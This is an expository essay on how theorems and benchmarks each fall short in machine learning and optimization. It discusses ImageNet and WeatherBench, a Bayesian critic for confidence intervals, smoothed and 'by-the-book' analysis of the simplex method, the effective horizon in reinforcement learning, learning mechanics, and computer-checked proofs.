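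ImageNet meets few of these conditions for accuracy. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, which poorly represents what people photograph. About a fifth of the images have several plausible labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. Its usual metric gives a model full credit if any of its five guesses is correct, however implausible the other four are. When experts supplied several labels per image, the ranking of the models stayed the same but the gaps between them shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images but not about how good they are, which agrees with Hardt.

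A benchmark ranking isn't always enough to choose a method, though. On WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, the neural network GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading physical model on several important measures. WeatherBench avoids the problem of reuse by switching to a new year's weather each year. But the forecast with the best score may still be the wrong one for someone who plans an electricity grid and mainly needs to know about storms. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. Under squared error, the best forecast is half a storm in both, because its average error is half that of a forecast that picks one town. GraphCast's longer forecasts are blurred in this way, and common metrics penalize missed storms too lightly.

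In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in the lives of young people, and every model did badly. Some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable in principle. The benchmark provides no evidence for any of the assumptions that conclusion would require: that the sample was large enough, that the survey had measured everything relevant, and that no untried method would have done better.

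## Ways of combining proof and measurement

Theorems and benchmarks both depend on assumptions that they cannot establish by themselves. Several groups have proposed ways to address this with measurement. Some simulate a guarantee on the user's own data, some restrict it to inputs that resemble real ones, and others judge a theory by whether its predictions come true.

### Checking a guarantee on the data at hand

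Many guarantees in statistics are exact only in the limit of infinite data. For example, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the sample is large enough. How often it does so with 500 records depends on the unknown distribution that produced them. *A Bayesian Critic for Frequentist Procedures* (Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability that such a guarantee fails.

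Their "critic" is an imaginary Bayesian who starts with beliefs about which distributions might have produced the data, then updates them using the sample. For any single distribution $P$, a computer can find out how well a procedure performs by drawing many datasets from $P$ and running the procedure on each. Beliefs about the distribution therefore imply beliefs about the procedure's performance. The critic's doubt is the probability that performance falls outside a tolerance chosen by the user. For a 95% interval and a tolerance of five percentage points,

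$$\text{doubt}=\Pr\big(\text{coverage under }P<90\%\;\big|\;\text{data}\big).$$

The default version, which uses a technique called the Bayesian bootstrap, does not require anyone to write down a prior:

1. Give each of the $N$ records a random weight, by drawing $N$ numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their sum. The weighted records are one guess at the true distribution.
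2. Calculate the quantity of interest from the weighted records. Under this guess, the result is the true value.
3. Draw $N$ records with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Run the procedure on them and note whether its interval contains the true value from step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 500 times to estimate the interval's coverage under this guess.
5. Repeat the whole process for 200 guesses. The doubt is the share of guesses for which coverage is below 90%.

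Andrews and colleagues first tried this on an experiment in which some of 16,181 citizens got a phone call encouraging them to vote. The calls raised turnout by an estimated 4.77 percentage points. The critic gave no reason to doubt this estimate or its interval, which agrees with the theory. It gave more reason to doubt the estimated cost per extra vote, about $17.46, which is the price of a call ($0.83) divided by the effect on turnout. The expected bias was $0.76, with a 28% probability that the bias exceeded 5% of the estimate.

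The bias arises because dividing by an uncertain number pushes the average up. If the estimated effect is equally likely to be 4 or 6 points, the average effect is 5, which corresponds to $16.60 per vote. But the two possible cost estimates are $20.75 and $13.83, and their average is $17.29. Econometricians know about this problem in general, and the critic estimates how large it is for this dataset.

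### Schooling, trials and elections

A harder case is a 1991 study by Angrist and Krueger of how much an extra year of school raises earnings. People who stay in school longer also differ in other ways, so the study used quarter of birth, which slightly affects how long the law requires a person to stay in school. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument. The estimated gain was about 8% per year of schooling. Later economists objected that the study used many instruments that were only weakly related to schooling, which can bias the estimate and make its confidence interval unreliable.

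The critic largely agreed. It gave a 26% probability that the bias exceeded 5% of the estimate, and a 20% probability that the 95% interval had coverage below 90%. It also assessed three intervals that econometricians had designed for weak instruments.

| Interval | Doubt about coverage |
|---|---|
| Original study (two-stage least squares) | 20% |
| S-statistic | almost 100% |
| K-statistic | 51% |
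| DRLM-statistic | 7% |

Two of the supposed remedies did worse than the original. The guarantees for the S-statistic and K-statistic assume that every instrument, used alone, would give exactly the same effect of schooling. The default prior assigns zero probability to exact agreement, so the critic was bound to doubt those guarantees. Andrews and colleagues consider this an advantage, since exact agreement is unlikely. An economist who believes the instruments agree exactly would need a critic with a different prior, and might get a different answer.

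They next examined 36 published studies of randomized trials, with 2,910 estimated effects in total. Alwyn Young had warned in an earlier paper that intervals are unreliable when one observation has high leverage, meaning a large influence on the result. The critic's average doubt about the 95% intervals was 4% for the third of studies with the lowest leverage, 10% for the middle third and 29% for the highest third. But leverage was an imperfect guide, since the critic's doubt was 57% for one interval with low leverage and zero for another with high leverage.

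The last application concerns the incumbency advantage in US House elections. The method compares districts where the Democrats narrowly won the previous election with districts where they narrowly lost, and estimates the jump in the Democrats' vote share in the next election at the threshold between losing and winning. Researchers can fit one polynomial curve to all the districts on each side, or fit a simple curve only to districts near the threshold.

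The default critic fails here because the jump is defined as a limit at a margin of exactly zero, and a reweighted list of past elections has no such limit. Andrews and colleagues therefore used a prior that smooths between similar elections. The original study's preferred estimate of the jump was 7.7 percentage points.

| Curve | Expected bias, in points | Doubt about bias | Doubt about coverage |
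|---|---|---|---|
| All districts, order 1 | 3.08 | 100% | 100% |
| All districts, order 2 | −3.56 | 100% | 100% |
| All districts, order 3 | 1.64 | 100% | 100% |
| All districts, order 4 | 0.12 | 18% | 2% |
| All districts, order 5 | −0.69 | 89% | 19% |
| All districts, order 6 | 0.54 | 76% | 2% |
| Nearby districts, order 1 | −0.03 | 0% | 0% |
| Nearby districts, order 2 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |

The result supports Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens's 2019 advice to use only nearby districts. It would have been hard to guess from theory alone that order 4 would do so much better than order 5.

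### Why the critic can doubt but not certify

A guarantee is a promise of good performance under every distribution that its audience considers plausible. If a reasonable critic thinks there is a 20% chance that an interval fails, then the interval fails under some plausible distributions, and readers with similar beliefs cannot rely on the promise. A critic's lack of doubt is less informative, because a reader with different beliefs may take seriously a distribution that the critic dismissed. If every reader shared the critic's beliefs, the critic could certify a guarantee, but then the researcher could report the critic's beliefs about the effect itself instead of a confidence interval.

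Andrews and colleagues prove that false alarms disappear with enough data. The critic's doubt about a guarantee goes to zero if the guarantee holds in large samples for all distributions close to the true one and the critic's beliefs converge on the true distribution. With a sample of ordinary size, the doubt still depends on the prior, as the schooling example shows.

The method also makes its own i.i.d. assumption, although each "observation" can be a whole cluster, such as a village. By default, it can only draw records that are already in the sample, so a rare kind of example that ruins a method but is missing from the data will also be missing from all 100,000 simulated datasets. For this reason, the default version would miss the hidden trigger in Luo and Barber's proof. Running a regression 100,000 times takes little compute, but nobody could train a large neural network that often,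 so in machine learning the critic is mostly useful for small models and for statistics calculated from test scores.

### Narrowing the class of inputs

Another approach is to prove the theorem for fewer inputs. The best-known example comes from linear programming, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear limits. Suppose a workshop earns $3 per table and $2 per chair, and can make at most 4 tables, 5 chairs and 7 items in total. The possible plans form a five-sided region, and the best plan is always at a corner.

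The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. It can start with no items (profit 0), move to 4 tables (12), and then move to 4 tables and 3 chairs (18). It stops there because the next corner, 2 tables and 5 chairs, earns only 16.

The simplex method routinely solves real problems, which can have millions of variables, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems shaped like a slightly squashed cube, on which the method can visit every corner. With 50 variables, visiting all $2^{50}$ corners would take about 36 years at a million per second.

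The first algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee, the ellipsoid method, is much slower than the simplex method in practice. As Roughgarden (2019) points out in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, anyone who took the worst case at face value would choose the wrong algorithm. (Interior-point methods, which came a few years later, have a good guarantee and are also fast.)

Theorists next tried average-case analysis. In the 1970s and 1980s they proved that the simplex method is fast on random problems, but random problems look nothing like an airline's scheduling problem. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An adversary picks any linear program, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint are not too large, and independent noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every number in the constraints. The algorithm's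 smoothed complexity is its expected running time on the noisy problem when the adversary has chosen the program that makes that time longest. This is the worst case if σ is zero, and the average case if σ is so large that the noise outweighs the adversary's choice.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed complexity that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. Bad problems are therefore brittle, since a little noise almost always destroys them. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, trace how the bound improved. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, ignoring constants and smaller terms, it went from

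$$\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}\quad\text{to}\quad\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}(\log n)^{7/4}.$$

With 10 variables, 100 constraints and a σ of 0.01, the original expression is about $10^{287}$ and the new one about 80,000. The original bound was a theoretical breakthrough, but as a prediction of running time it was as vacuous as the early generalization bounds for neural networks. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can improve the dependence on σ by more than logarithmic factors.

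### Does the noise resemble real problems?

The main objection to smoothed analysis is that its noisy problems do not resemble real ones either. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, note that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a typical linear program are non-zero, because most constraints involve only a few variables. Adding noise to every entry makes all of them non-zero. Spielman and Teng knew about this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. But even with that kind of noise, at least one common version of the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cube.

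The theorem also seems to imply bad advice. Its bound improves with more noise, which suggests that rounding the data should speed up a solver, but solver manuals recommend entering numbers as precisely as possible. The noise is also hard to interpret as measurement error. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing a constraint's coefficients by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients look arbitrary but must be related in a way that independent noise destroys.

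Bach and colleagues propose "by-the-book" analysis, in which researchers study how people use an algorithm before choosing their assumptions. They read source code, user manuals and textbooks on implementation, and interviewed solver developers. They found that every high-quality solver scales its inputs, accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount, and slightly shifts the constraints' limits when that helps. With these features in the model, they proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average over the random shifts that the software itself makes.

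They object to first proving a bound in terms of whichever parameters make the mathematics easy and then looking for reasons why those parameters might be small in practice. Much of the theory in earlier sections developed in that order, including the convergence proofs that assume smoothness.

In other problems, a narrower class of inputs can be easier to justify. A computer's cache holds a limited number of pages of data, and when it is full, a page must be discarded to make room for each new one. A rule for choosing that page fails when a program requests a page that is not in the cache. In the worst case, every deterministic rule fails on 100% of requests, so worst-case analysis does not distinguish good rules from bad ones. But real programs tend to request the same pages again soon. Roughgarden describes a theorem that measures this tendency by the number of different pages in any $w$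 consecutive requests. If that number is never more than about $\sqrt w$, then discarding the page that has gone unused for longest fails on at most about 1% of requests with a cache of 10,000 pages. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee, and discarding the page that has been in the cache longest has a worse one. An engineer can check the assumption by counting pages in a log, although future requests may not satisfy it.

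Narrowing the range of assumed inputs can also go too far. Roughgarden's example is a random network in which any two people are friends with probability one half, except for a hidden group who are all friends with each other. If the group is large enough, a program can find it by listing the people with the most friends. This works only because the rest of the network is uniform. If an adversary removes friendships between members and outsiders, the program fails, even though the group is now more distinct. Theorists therefore sometimes let an adversary make such seemingly helpful changes, to rule out methods that rely on incidental features of the model.

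### A new algorithm and an old conjecture

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-written proofs of two results about linear programming, which Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. One result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it takes is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. For the ellipsoid method, the bound also grows with the number of digits in the data. Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm had been one of the big open questions in optimization.

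Developers have to implement the new algorithm and time it against existing solvers on real problems to find out whether it is useful, because the theorem does not by itself establish which solver is fastest. The ellipsoid method also had the best worst-case guarantee of its day, but it was slower in practice than the simplex method.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners of such a region. Without short paths, no rule for choosing the next corner can make the textbook simplex method fast on every problem. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. By an AI's estimate, the smallest counterexample has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. More importantly, real solvers shift the limits and tolerate small errors, so they do not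 walk along exact corners. Huiberts had already helped prove that the simplex method takes polynomial time when the limits are shifted, so the disproof means that shifting them provably speeds up the method.

### Scoring theories against many environments

Reinforcement learning has a similar gap between theory and practice. In this kind of learning, a program chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, works very well in some environments and fails completely in others. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked whether any theory could predict the environments in which it works.

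"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" compares how much experience theoretical bounds require with how much two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed in practice. It uses 155 environments from common benchmarks, all deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A complete table of situations, actions and outcomes for each environment made it possible to calculate the bounds exactly. The older bounds did not correlate well with whether the algorithms succeeded or failed.

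A simple property did better. Suppose a learner tries each possible next action, plays randomly from then on, and records the average score. In many environments, the action with the best average is also the best action for an expert. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed in these environments and fail in the others.

The researchers generalized this property into a number they call the effective horizon. Let $A$ be the number of actions, and suppose the learner has to try every sequence of $k$ actions, with $m$ random continuations of each, to identify the best next action. That takes $mA^k$ attempts per decision. The effective horizon is the $H$ for which this equals $A^H$, so

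$$H=k+\log_A m,$$

for the best choice of $k$. Take a game with 4 actions and 100 steps. If looking one action ahead is enough and each action needs 64 random continuations, a decision takes 256 attempts, and $H$ is 4. Learning the whole game takes 25,600 attempts. Trying every possible sequence of 100 actions would take about $10^{60}$.

Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and DQN more closely than earlier bounds did on all four measures the researchers used. They also predicted the effect of the common practice of giving extra rewards for partial progress, which older theories could not account for. In 2024, the same researchers and Banghua Zhu extended the idea to environments with chance events. They designed an algorithm simple enough to analyse, which explores at random and then plans only a few steps ahead. Its performance again correlated strongly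 with that of PPO and DQN.

Jiang and colleagues applied the same test to generalization measures, with weaker results. But the effective horizon is better at explaining success than predicting it, because calculating it exactly requires the complete table of an environment, and someone who has that table can work out the best actions directly. The correlation was also measured on a particular collection of environments, so it is itself a benchmark result.

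### Predicting the average case

Most guarantees in learning theory bound the worst case, and some theorists now think this is the wrong aim for neural networks. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging that is more like physics than classical learning theory. They call it learning mechanics. In training, gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through space. Learning mechanics aims for accurate predictions of typical behaviour instead of rigorous worst-case bounds, just as physicists do not usually try to bound the worst thing a gas could do.

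The programme draws on five kinds of work. Theorists exactly solve simplified networks, such as those without non-linear steps. They study limits such as infinite width. They look for simple empirical laws. They look for ways to separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training, as in transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. Finally, they look for behaviour that appears across many architectures and tasks, since such behaviour probably has a general explanation.

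Scaling laws are the clearest example of the procedure. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. Suppose the loss can never fall below 1.5, and that it is 2.5 for a small model and 2.3 for one trained with ten times the computing power. The part above that minimum has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8. If it follows a power law, each further tenfold increase in computing power multiplies it by 0.8, so a model with a thousand times the original computing power should have a loss of about 2.01. The developers then train that model and compare its loss with the prediction. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts such laws among the few predictions in deep learning that hold across many orders of magnitude, although researchers keep revising their exact form.

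Simon and colleagues argue that networks with billions of weights could have a simple theory, which sceptics doubt. The architecture, data and learning rule are all explicit, and a researcher can record every weight and gradient and repeat an experiment as often as needed. Few sciences have such easy access to what they study. Simon and colleagues accept that the interactions are extremely complicated, but point out that physicists describe fluids, which are also complicated, with a few summary quantities instead of following each molecule. A theory that described every detail would be too large to be useful anyway.

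They also set standards for judging the programme. The theory should start from the basic equations of training, make numerical predictions that simple experiments can confirm, and greatly reduce the need to search for settings. It should also state where it stops working. They expect it to break down for many small or specially constructed networks, which worst-case theorists use as counterexamples.

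Nguyen is less optimistic about the analogy with physics. In a mature science, a question usually belongs to a particular level, such as the atom or the cell, but in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the optimizer or the data. Most regularities in deep learning also apply only to closely related settings, whereas the same gravity acts on Earth and holds the Moon in orbit.

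A more basic objection is that the cases that matter are sometimes atypical. A prediction of average loss is what a developer needs to plan a training run, but it is little help to someone worried about a rare failure. A model could have precisely the predicted loss and still give dangerous advice once in a million conversations. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, but for that purpose it will have to describe unusual cases as well.

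### Where the burden of evidence falls

These proposals differ on who is responsible for justification. Andrews and colleagues say it is whoever analyses a particular dataset, while Bach and colleagues say it is theorists, who must show where their assumptions came from.

Nguyen argues that whether guarantees can replace benchmarks depends on what people want to know, and separates three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigour is the standard for scientific knowledge, which requires results that others can reproduce, predict and explain. Operational rigour is whatever makes a system perform reliably in use, such as testing, monitoring and benchmarks. Aircraft engineers derive their tests from well-understood physics, but Nguyen argues that AI developers use operational rigour as a substitute for understanding.

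The substitution works unusually well in AI because developers can optimize a system directly for the score that measures it. Doctors cannot improve a drug this way because they cannot test it on a million patients overnight. Nguyen thinks progress towards more general abilities may continue in this way. He thinks alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is different because it also concerns what a system must never do. A benchmark can test only the situations that someone thought to include, and the system might misbehave in others. The case for theory is therefore strongest in alignment, but theory cannot yet meet the need. Nguyen notes that there is no generally reliable way even to recognize when an input differs too much from the training data.

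In a 2026 position paper, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez argues that whoever proposes a theory should make it testable. He complains of a "transfer gap" in which theorems about idealized networks rarely predict anything an experimenter could observe in a real one, so experiments usually cannot count against them. He proposes deriving from each idea a signature, a pattern that should appear in modern models if the idea is right, and designing an experiment specifically to look for it.

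One of his examples is the neural tangent kernel. It shows up as a close match between a real network and its linearized version early in training, which fades as the features begin to change. Another example starts from a theorem about linear classifiers. If training pushes towards the widest possible gap between classes, that gap should keep growing after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, and researchers have observed this too.

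Diaz-Rodriguez also gives a hypothetical example of evidence he considers sufficient. A simplified model of attention suggests that a language model should stick more closely to its topic as the prompt gets longer. To test this, a researcher could take prompts of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents and measure how similar each continuation is to its prompt. An older kind of network without attention would serve as a control, because the idea predicts no such trend there. A flat or falling trend in the language models would refute the idea. He argues that reviewers should not then demand larger models or a higher leaderboard rank, because such demands mainly exclude researchers with little money.

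He discusses the objection that people can tune a custom experiment, perhaps without noticing, until it confirms the explanation they prefer. This is harder to do with a shared benchmark. He answers that explicit predictions and controls make a targeted test just as rigorous. That seems right if researchers fix the prediction before they see the data, but he also allows exceptions and accepts patterns such as "usually increasing", which leaves considerable room for interpretation. Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that their rankings have held up on new data, and there is no equivalent evidence yet for tailored experiments. A hospital choosing between two classifiers also still needs their error rates, however well someone has confirmed the mechanism behind them.

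### What computer-checked proofs settle

Proofs are becoming easier to produce. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of AI-written mathematics, listed 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone by 7 October 2026. Some come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Huiberts believed the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture without reading it because it came with a Lean certificate. In the same post, Huiberts calls the model behind the conjecture "a gross oversimplification" of how solvers work. These judgments are compatible because Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, while only someone who knows the software can say whether a solver moves between exact corners.

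The same division applies to learning theory. A computer check could have exposed the error in Adam's original convergence proof, which other researchers reported about four years later. It would not have helped with proofs that assume smoothness, because those proofs are valid but the networks do not meet the assumption. Lean also cannot establish whether a hospital's patients next year will be exchangeable with last year's. When correct proofs take little effort, it is easier to prove a theorem under convenient assumptions and look for a justification afterwards, which Bach and colleagues warn against. Most of the remaining work is then in choosing the right assumptions and checking them against real data and software.
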